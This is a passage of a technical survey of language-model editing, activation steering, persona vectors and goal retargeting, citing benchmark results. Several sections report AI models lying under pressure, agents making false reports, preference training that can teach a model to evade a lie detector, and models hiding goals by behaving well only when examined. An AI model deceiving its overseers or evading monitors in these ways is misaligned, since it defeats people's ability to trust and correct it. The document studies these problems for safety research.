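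| Key | Output before | Output after, C = identity | Output after, (0.6,0.8) common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) | (0.64,0.36) |
| (0.6,0.8) | (0.6,0.8) | (0,1.4) | (0.51,0.89) |

When C is the identity, the edit maps the new key as intended and leaves the output for (0,1) unchanged, but (0.6,0.8) overlaps with the new key, so its output shifts by 60% of the correction. When (0.6,0.8) is common, C makes that shift much smaller, but the output for the rarer key (0,1) now changes too. Real keys have thousands of entries, which leaves more room for keys that don't overlap, but similar subjects may still have overlapping keys.

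### Scoring an edit

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert into a model. It provides three main scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same measure on rephrased prompts. Specificity is measured on prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is true, and is the share on which the model still gives that answer the higher probability. For example, after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

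These scores compare only two answers, so a model too damaged to favour either would get about 50% on all three. Other benchmarks use the same names for stricter measures, such as whether the new answer is the model's top prediction.

The table gives the 2022 results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact edits.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
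| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the fact but also changed many answers about similar subjects. Limiting the weight changes prevented much of this damage, but then the edit often failed on rephrased prompts. ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three scores. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

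An edit works in only one direction. If an edit teaches a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark, the model still needs a second edit to name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this as confirmation that those layers store facts.

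But averages can match even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each through the MLP layers, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

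The strength of a layer's tracing effect for a fact barely predicted how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The relationship may be weak partly because there was little variation left to explain, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But that can't be the whole reason, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and other editing methods, including some whose success depended much less on the layer. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, where knowing the location should help more. Across all these variants, tracing explained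 at most another 3.2% of the variation. One of the larger effects came from an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to restore the right answer after the researchers added noise to the subject. Even there, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than following the traces.

Causal tracing can still be right despite this result, because it measures where the activations carry information about a fact, while editing tests where a change to the weights can override that fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit to another layer can outweigh what the model already stores. Tracing also identified the last token of the subject as important, and ROME works best there on average.

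The result does undermine the use of successful edits as evidence of where a model stores a fact. If an edit works almost equally well where tracing finds little information about the fact, its success at layer 6 is not evidence that the fact was stored there. The experiments covered short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the relationship could differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

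### Thousands of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands at once by spreading the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, MEMIT first finds the vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits the layers in order, starting at layer 3. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

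At each layer, the change to W is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the corrections they need. C₀ is C multiplied by a number that sets how much weight existing facts get. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to map exactly to its value, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise between new and old facts. In the two-number example with C₀ as the identity, this formula applies only half the correction, so (1,0) maps to (0.5,0.5) and (0.6,0.8) maps to (0.3,1.1). The edit is weaker, but it changes the overlapping key's output less.

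MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch, with 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalisation and 73.7% specificity. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored between 50.2% and 50.4% on all three measures, about what choosing between the two answers at random would give. ROME's performance had started to fall by 32 edits.

MEMIT's result depends on having all the facts at the start, but corrections usually arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT one fact at a time. As the edits accumulated, the models gradually lost earlier edits and gave more wrong answers about other subjects, and eventually they broke down. MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. Some damage is likely to accumulate, because each edit slightly disturbs overlapping keys and the next edit starts from the disturbed matrix.

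### Restricting edits to unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by allowing only changes that existing keys would not register. If the columns of K₀ are the keys to protect, they construct a matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. They then replace the change Δ with ΔP, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

Every protected key keeps its old output, however large the edit. In the two-number example, fully protecting (0.6,0.8) still allows (1,0) to map to (0,1), but (0,1) then maps to (0.75,0.25). Protecting both (0.6,0.8) and (0,1) would leave no direction for the edit.

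Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and count a direction as unused if the keys for those facts barely extend along it, so the protection is approximate and covers only keys that resemble the sample. They add a separate term to protect earlier edits.

The AlphaEdit paper compares its method with MEMIT over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, made in successive batches of 100. AlphaEdit had 98.9% efficacy and 94.2% generalisation, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. Specificity fell from 89.5% before any edits to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. So even with the mathematical guarantee, AlphaEdit changed many answers about similar subjects. The model's scores on six general language tests held up through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits.

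Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the three main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued editing beyond that number. The table shows efficacy.

| Model | No edits | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
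| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |

All four models were near 50% at 5,000 edits, which suggests a breakdown rather than a partial loss of edits. GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, because 5,000 further edits shouldn't restore the earlier ones. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or comes from a fault in the evaluation. Other tests also showed damage at high edit counts. Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and the model became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

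AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% efficacy after 2,000 edits, but reached only 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma rescales each MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect this breaks the method's assumptions. They also report a failure on Phi-3, but their setup gave near-random answer probabilities for that model even before editing, so this result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

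### More realistic tests

A model can prefer "Rome" to "Paris" and still not give a usable answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions that models had answered wrongly, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. Edited copies of Llama-2-7b-chat answered an average of 38.5% of these questions correctly. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. Editing research typically reports success rates of about 96%.

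To find the cause of the gap, Yang and colleagues changed the test conditions in stages, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model continues from its own words, not from the correct answer's | 85.1% | 78.6% |
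| A language model judges the answer, instead of a count of matching tokens | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last change had the largest effect on both methods. The usual test cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides any text after it. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Others added false information after the right answer. So some of the drop came from models that had learned the new answer but could not stop generating text after it. This is a serious problem for users, but it doesn't show that the edit failed to change the fact.

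After 1,000 successive single edits, models edited with ROME answered 0.1% of the questions correctly, and those edited with MEMIT at most 0.2%. Even under the usual, less strict conditions, ROME scored no more than 11.4% and MEMIT no more than 5.8%, so the stricter test wasn't the main reason for the low scores. A form of fine-tuning did best, scoring between 22.9% and 53.1% depending on the model. Making all 1,000 MEMIT edits in one batch helped, but no batch method exceeded 30%. Yang and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit, so its accuracy under these conditions is unknown.

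Editing may also make a model produce the new answer without learning the new fact. A model that outputs "Rome" whenever someone mentions the Eiffel Tower would score well on efficacy and generalisation, but it would fail if asked for a city where the tower is not. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models with negated questions and fact-checking questions. It found that even leading methods often succeed through such shortcuts, and it compares current editing methods to adversarial attacks, which use small changes to force a chosen output.

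### Facts that should change too

If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would also be in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences of an edit ripple effects and introduces a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. The leading editing methods of the time often failed to make the implied changes.

Geva and colleagues' account of recall may explain why changing the Eiffel Tower's stored city can leave its country unchanged. The model may recall "France" directly from the vector at "Tower" instead of working it out from the city.

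Ripple effects also include applying the new fact when the subject is called by another name and leaving the subject's other properties unchanged. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models do worst on questions that combine two facts, and performance generally falls as the number of reasoning steps increases. According to *ChainEdit* (2025), however, the hardest kind is logical generalisation, in which a model has to combine the new fact with rules it already knows. The paper also describes earlier work proposing that an edit is more likely to disturb facts whose internal representations are similar to that of the edited fact, which fits the overlapping keys in the two-number example.

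### Editing the weights or changing the prompt

A much simpler way to give a model a new fact is to put it in the prompt, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". On RippleEdits, one method of this kind did better than the methods that changed the weights. The model can combine the new fact with other knowledge, such as which country Rome is in. The weights stay the same, so damage can't build up over thousands of corrections, and removing the sentence undoes the change.

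But the corrected fact has to be in every prompt where it matters. With thousands of corrections, the developer needs a way to select the relevant ones, and each takes up space in the prompt. The old fact remains in the weights, which is a problem if the aim is to remove dangerous or private information, because anyone who controls the prompt can leave the correction out. Editing the weights avoids these problems only if the edit is thorough, and the failures on negation and implied facts suggest it often isn't.

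The RippleEdits comparison is from 2023 and covers single edits, so it doesn't show how prompting compares with newer editing methods or how well it handles thousands of corrections. Yang and colleagues didn't test prompting but acknowledge that it might work better for answering questions. For a developer who only needs a model to give up-to-date answers, the evidence favours putting the fact in the prompt.

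## Steering and training a model through a located representation

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights as ROME and its successors do. A developer can therefore adjust the strength of the steering or switch it off at any time. Researchers mostly use steering on general tendencies, such as honesty or flattery, rather than single facts.

### Adding a direction and removing it

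The two basic operations are adding a multiple α of a direction v to an activation h, which gives h + αv, and projecting v out of h, which gives h − (h·v)v if v has length 1.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so h scores h·v = 2 for the concept. Adding v to h with α = 5 gives (5, 5), which scores 7. Projecting v out of h gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whatever its score. Projection removes only an activation's component along v, so it would leave (0.8,−0.6) unchanged because its score is 0. Subtracting 2v from that activation would lower its score to −2, which may represent the opposite of the concept and not just its absence.

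The vector (0.8,−0.6) is also the part of h perpendicular to v, so adding multiples of v to h never changes it. But transformer layers usually rescale an activation to a standard size before using it, so the effect of this part depends on its size relative to the whole activation.

| α | Steered activation | Score along v | Unrelated part, as a share of total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2,1) | 2 | 45% |
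| 5 | (5,5) | 7 | 14% |
| 20 | (14,17) | 22 | 5% |

In a real model, the unrelated part includes the sentence's grammar and topic. If α is too large, later layers have little of this information left for predicting the next word. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the damage similarly, assuming that training keeps activations near a limited region and that later layers become unreliable outside it.

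*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) found that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), as the steering strength α grew, the effect of steering levelled off and the text became sharply more repetitive and less natural. Users still choose α by trial and error, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026).

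### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model more truthful. On TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions, they found a 40% gap between a probe's accuracy in classifying answers and the model's accuracy in answering. The gap suggested that the activations contained information missing from the model's answers, although recognising a true answer is also easier than writing one.

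The researchers first looked for the attention heads whose output had most to do with truth. They ran the model on questions paired with true and false answers, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained a linear probe on it. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They chose the 48 best of the model's 1,024 heads and shifted the output x of each one to

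x′ = x + ασθ.

Here θ is the head's truthful direction and σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ. With α = 15 and σ = 0.2, the activations would shift by 3 along θ. The researchers applied the shift at every token of the answer.

A model could get a perfect truthfulness score by always answering "I have no comment", which is never false. The main measure therefore multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The table gives results with each method allowed to use 5% of the questions.

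| Method | Truthful × informative | Truthful |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Intervention and example answers | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Steering beat fine-tuning, but putting example answers in the prompt worked better than either. Steering helped more in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, where the combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. That test used half the questions to find the directions and the other half to measure the result, then swapped the two halves.

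The choice of direction mattered as much as the choice of heads. In a separate comparison, steering along the difference between the average true and false activations raised LLaMA's combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's direction raised it only to 34.8% and a random direction to 31.2%. Marks and Tegmark also found that the difference between averages worked better than a probe's direction in one of their models.

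The intervention made LLaMA worse at predicting ordinary web text, and stronger settings made it answer "I have no comment" more often. With the same directions and settings, accuracy on three other question sets rose by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points, much less than on TruthfulQA.

### Three ways to control a representation

Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues compared several ways of steering towards honesty. The simplest adds one fixed direction to every activation. Another adds a contrast vector, which depends on the input. The model processes the same question twice, once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and the contrast vector is the difference between the two activations. This method takes more than three times as much computation.

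Their third method, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), trains the effect of the contrast vector into the model. It attaches small adjustable matrices to the attention weights and trains them to minimise

‖r_new − (r + α(r⁺ − r⁻))‖,

where r is the original activation for an ordinary prompt, r⁺ and r⁻ are the activations under the truthful and untruthful instructions, and r_new is the activation with the matrices attached. After training, the model runs at its normal speed.

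The researchers tested these methods on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where a model gets a question right if it gives the true option the highest probability.

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Fixed direction | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The larger model gained 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a record at the time, which brought it close to GPT-4. The directions came from general instructions, not from TruthfulQA questions, so the model hadn't simply learned the test. Asking the model directly to be more truthful did not help.

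LoRRA also changed behaviour in text-based games that score players for harmful and power-seeking choices. Steering the 13-billion-parameter model away from such choices lowered its power score from 105.4 to 99.9 and its immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4, without lowering its reward in the games. The changes are small, but they show that the method can affect a series of decisions as well as single answers.

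### Why a truthfulness score can mislead

Zou and colleagues attributed much of the low TruthfulQA score to dishonesty, because probes could identify true answers that the models ranked below false ones. But a model may give a common misconception a high probability because it appears often in text, without asserting anything it believes to be false. Steering might also raise the score by making the model prefer sceptical answers, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens.

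The score also can't separate a change in honesty from a change in accuracy. Suppose a model represents Sydney as Australia's capital. If steering made it output "Canberra", it would become more truthful but less honest.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy by comparing a model's claims under pressure with the beliefs it states without pressure. By 2025 most leading models scored well on truthfulness tests, yet they often lied under this pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. Representation engineering improved honesty on MASK, which is better evidence for steering than the TruthfulQA results. Some MASK questions don't require a separate measure of belief because, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains, the prompts supply the relevant facts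 and then encourage the model to contradict them.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) tested steering on false reports by AI agents. The directions that best detected these lies did not reduce them, and strong steering could destroy the reports. A separate honesty direction, almost at right angles to the best lie detector, lowered the share of lies to 45%, compared with 67% for a random direction of the same strength. It made 30 reports honest that were lies under random steering, but 11 reports changed from honest to false. It also preserved only 80% of the reports, compared with 96% for the random direction.

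### Inputs on which steering backfires

Averages like these can hide many cases where steering does the opposite of what the researcher wants. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs in 40 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours and character traits. They steered two chat models at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how far each model favoured the answer that showed the trait, and fitted a line to the results for each input. A positive slope means steering worked on that input, and a negative slope means it backfired.

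On several datasets, nearly half of the inputs had negative slopes. If half of the inputs had a slope of 3 and the rest a slope of −1, the average would be 1, so reporting only the average would make the vector look effective.

Some of the variation came from the test format. The researchers had placed the desired answer under "A" and "B" equally often, which should have kept the vector from encoding a letter. Even so, steering worked better when the desired answer was under one letter than under the other, and the better letter differed between datasets. On many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

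The steering vectors usually still worked when the researchers changed the prompt, though less well on average. They transferred best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety, because developers would most want to steer a model when it behaves unusually.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) partly explains why steering vectors are unreliable. A steering vector is usually the average of many differences between paired activations. When the individual differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and produced the opposite of the intended effect on fewer inputs. The average was a poor guide to any single input when the directions varied widely. A developer can check how similar the directions are before steering the model.

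The effect also depends on where the direction comes from. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) subtracted deception directions from a model that sometimes made things up without being told to deceive. One direction came from the model's activations during its spontaneous deceptive replies. Subtracting a small amount of this direction lowered the fabrication rate from 6.2% to 2.3%, but subtracting three times as much raised it to 35.8%. Six random directions, each tested at the higher strength, gave rates between 3.1% and 11.8%, so disturbing the model's activations in general probably doesn't explain the rise. A direction from the last token of the prompt did not cause such a large increase.

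### Prompting and fine-tuning as competitors

A developer who wants different behaviour can also ask for it in the prompt or fine-tune the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these options on 500 concepts, using two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated requests. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the request and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

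3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which falls to zero if any of the three scores does. A reply that mentioned the bridge constantly but ignored the request would therefore score zero.

The researchers also tested how well each method could detect the concept in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
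| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear Artificial Tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns a single direction for both detecting and producing a concept. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind it on the larger one. The linear probe had almost the same AUROC as the difference of means but less than half its steering score, so a method that detects a concept well can again be poor at changing behaviour.

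Prompting has an advantage in this test because a cooperative model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge. A model that conceals something might ignore an instruction to be honest. Steering could be more useful with such a model, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

Work from 2026 has narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features could perform almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark if researchers used labelled data to choose and name them. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt strongly changes the activations at some tokens and barely affects others, while common steering methods don't follow this pattern. They trained small models to predict how strongly to steer each token. These models outperformed existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on the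 benchmark.

Steering sometimes works better than prompting. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) tested both as ways to make a model ask seven kinds of question. Prompting did fairly well on two of them and steering did better on the others, but the model's output became less fluent as the steering strength increased.

The comparison with fine-tuning is also mixed. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether steering could stop models from judging an argument by how believable it sounded instead of whether it was logically valid. On a score that penalised this bias, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 95.0 in English with steering and 98.6 with fine-tuning. Steering models away from an argument's content also suppressed information they needed for other tasks, and their performance on factual tests fell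 sharply.

### Persona vectors

Steering can also limit what a model learns from harmful training data. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to automatically find a direction for a character trait from its name and a short description. A program writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, then takes the difference between the activations for the two kinds of reply. The researchers focused on "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

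The score along a persona vector rose before the model began a reply that showed the trait, so a developer could use it as a warning. The researchers could also track the score during training, which is useful because training can change a model's character in unexpected ways. In one experiment, training on wrong answers to maths problems increased all three traits.

Subtracting the vector after training reversed much of this change but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers then tried adding the vector for the unwanted trait during training, which they compare to a vaccine. Suppose the harmful examples are easiest to fit when activations score 3 points higher for "evil". Ordinary training would change the weights to produce that rise, which would remain afterwards. If the researchers add 3v during training, fitting the examples requires less change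 to the weights. When training ends, they stop adding the vector and the "evil" score returns to roughly its original level. In their tests, this limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

Persona vectors can also help developers choose training data. The researchers measured how strongly examples from a large collection of real conversations activated each trait's vector. Training on the highest-scoring examples increased the trait more than training on random ones, even after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Requests for romantic role-play, for instance, tended to activate the sycophancy vector.

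These methods only protect against traits that someone has thought to name, and a vector may not capture every form of the trait it is named for. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted the replies used to build an "evil" vector by motive. Few showed harm done out of idealism or wounded pride, so a monitor built on that vector might miss such harm. The vectors also changed throughout a model's initial training, mostly early on, which suggests that developers should extract them again instead of reusing an early version.

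A steering vector can control a trait it wasn't derived from. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector built for that purpose in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model. A drop in sycophancy therefore doesn't show that researchers have found the model's representation of sycophancy. The steered models made no new errors on 16 factual questions, but that is too few to rule out wider damage.

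### Training with a lie detector

Developers could also use a lie detector's score to decide which replies training should reward. They commonly train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of replies, and someone who doesn't notice a lie may prefer it to the truth. Careful checking would catch more lies but cost more. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a compromise. Careful reviewers label a small share of the replies, and researchers train a probe on those labels. The probe then flags suspected lies in the rest for closer review.

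The test used about 65,000 artificial examples, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently. According to the assistant's instructions, the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the assistant can either admit this or deny it. Truthful replies earned a reward of 1, and lies that the probe detected earned −1. Lies that it missed earned 2, to imitate reviewers who prefer a lie when they don't notice it.

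Training of this kind can produce either an honest model or one that tells lies the detector misses, so a drop in flags is not enough to show that a model has become honest. Cundy and Gleave recommend checking for honesty with a monitor that was not used in training. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and every lie contradicted information in the conversation. The results don't show what would happen if the lies concerned a hidden goal and reviewers had no such information to check against.

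## Changing the goal a model pursues

Steering can make a model lie less often without changing its goal. A model trained to promote one company's products could stop making false claims and still promote the products by leaving out everything unfavourable. Developers would have to change the goal to prevent this.

### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a way to do this that he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

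1. Find the model's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the general process that the model uses to search for plans.
3. Rewire that process so that it takes the concept as its goal.

A general search process accepts many different goals and returns a plan for each:

plan = Search(goal, situation).

A researcher can steer a model without knowing what it is planning, or whether it plans at all. For instance, researchers can use a persona vector for sycophancy to change how much a model flatters people without identifying any goal the flattery serves. Retargeting would leave the planning process intact and replace the goal it receives. If this worked, the model would apply all its planning ability to the new goal, even in situations nobody had tested.

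The proposal depends on two assumptions. The first is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2023) describes as the claim that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If it holds, a capable model will already have a concept close to "what the user intends", and researchers only have to find it.

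The second assumption is that training produces a general search process whose goal researchers can swap. Wentworth expects this partly because planning problems contain smaller ones. Someone travelling from London to Rome also has to plan how to get to the airport, and a planner can handle both problems by running the same process with different goals.

Alignment researchers distinguish choosing the right goal (outer alignment) from making the model pursue it (inner alignment). Retargeting would solve the second problem by setting the goal directly, but it wouldn't help with the first. Wentworth did not think the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that developers would have to retarget a model repeatedly during training, before it could become both capable and misaligned.

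### Planners built for one goal

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that capable models would rely on general search. He argued that considering every possible plan takes far too much computation, so a model might compare only ten plans, or a million. Its choice would then depend mostly on the shortcuts that produced those candidates. If the shortcuts suited the old goal, changing the goal used in the final comparison wouldn't help much.

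Shah applied this to A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. At each step, A* continues from the location n with the lowest value of

f(n) = distance travelled to n + h(n),

where h(n) is an estimate of the distance from n to the goal. Suppose the search starts at (0,0) with the goal at (10,0), and researchers move the goal to (0,10) without changing h. The location (3,0) still scores 3 + 7 = 10, while (0,3) scores 3 + 10.4 = 13.4, so A* keeps exploring towards the old goal.

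Wentworth replied that a planner can produce such estimates automatically by solving a relaxed problem, an easier version of the real one with some constraints removed. Without walls, the shortest route through a maze would be a straight line, and the length of that line is a usable estimate for any start and goal. When the two scores are recalculated for (0,10), they swap, and the search heads the right way. He thinks good shortcuts depend mostly on the environment, so many would still work if the goal changed.

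Chess is a harder case for Wentworth. Another commenter, Mark Xu, pointed out that the chess program Stockfish combines search with shortcuts that are useful only for winning. If researchers gave it a goal based on how many pawns it had instead, its method of judging positions would be useless, and its tables of solved endgames would probably need recalculating. Xu expects training to favour specialised planners because they achieve more with the same computation, so a retargeted model would be at a disadvantage against unmodified models.

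One reply was that such specialised systems would not be general enough to pose the greatest danger. Another was that inefficiency in retargeted models would be acceptable if developers could retarget every powerful model. Xu thought the inefficiency would matter even with moderate competition.

Relaxed problems prove that general shortcuts exist, but training may not find them. Stockfish only has to win at chess, whereas language models train on a huge variety of tasks, which should favour more general methods. Experiments are needed to find out how general those methods are.

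A model with a general search process may also use it for many goals at once. Shah pointed out that another part of the model must choose which problem the search works on, and that this part might be the one that needs aligning. Wentworth replied that researchers should replace only the goal of the "outermost call", the search that starts all the others, and let that search set subgoals as before. Shah accepted that a model could work this way, but he still expected search to play a smaller role than the proposal requires.

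### Vague concepts and hidden goals

To retarget an agent, researchers need to know which goal they want. They also need to know how the agent encodes that goal, as *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) points out. The agent's concept of the goal may be too vague, because a model learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. In ordinary conversations, what users intend and what they would approve of are nearly always the same, so a model might not learn to distinguish them. A planner aimed at such a concept might find plans that users would approve of but didn't intend, such as replacing the diamond in the vault with a convincing fake.

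Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's internal terms than "human values". A reader commenting on *The Plan* (2025), his latest annual update, argues that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so a differently designed mind may have no natural equivalent. Language models learn from text full of these concepts, which counts against the objection, but a model can predict how people use the word "love" without having a concept precise enough to serve as a goal.

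Finding the goal a model already has may be harder than finding a concept. Researchers can locate a network's concept of stripes by showing it striped pictures, but another commenter on Wentworth's proposal noted that no comparable set of inputs exists for a model's own intentions. Researchers would have to infer the goal from behaviour, and a model that behaved well whenever they examined it would mislead them, as the Bird Labs model would mislead an auditor who tested it only as a free user. If researchers did not know the goal, they might retarget a process that handles minor tasks and miss the one that serves the goal.

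Shah prefers methods that remain useful when interpretability tools are weak. In a debate between two models, for example, even a rough reading of one model's activations could give the other some evidence to cite. Retargeting needs much more precise tools.

A different commenter suggested that even if developers couldn't change the goal of a search process, they could read it and restart training with different settings until the goal was the one they wanted. But this would select for models that pass the goal detector, so it carries the same risk of evasion as training with a lie detector.

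### Redirecting a maze solver

Researchers have tested parts of the proposal on small agents that learned from rewards. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. Using three measures of distance, such as how far away the cheese was, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

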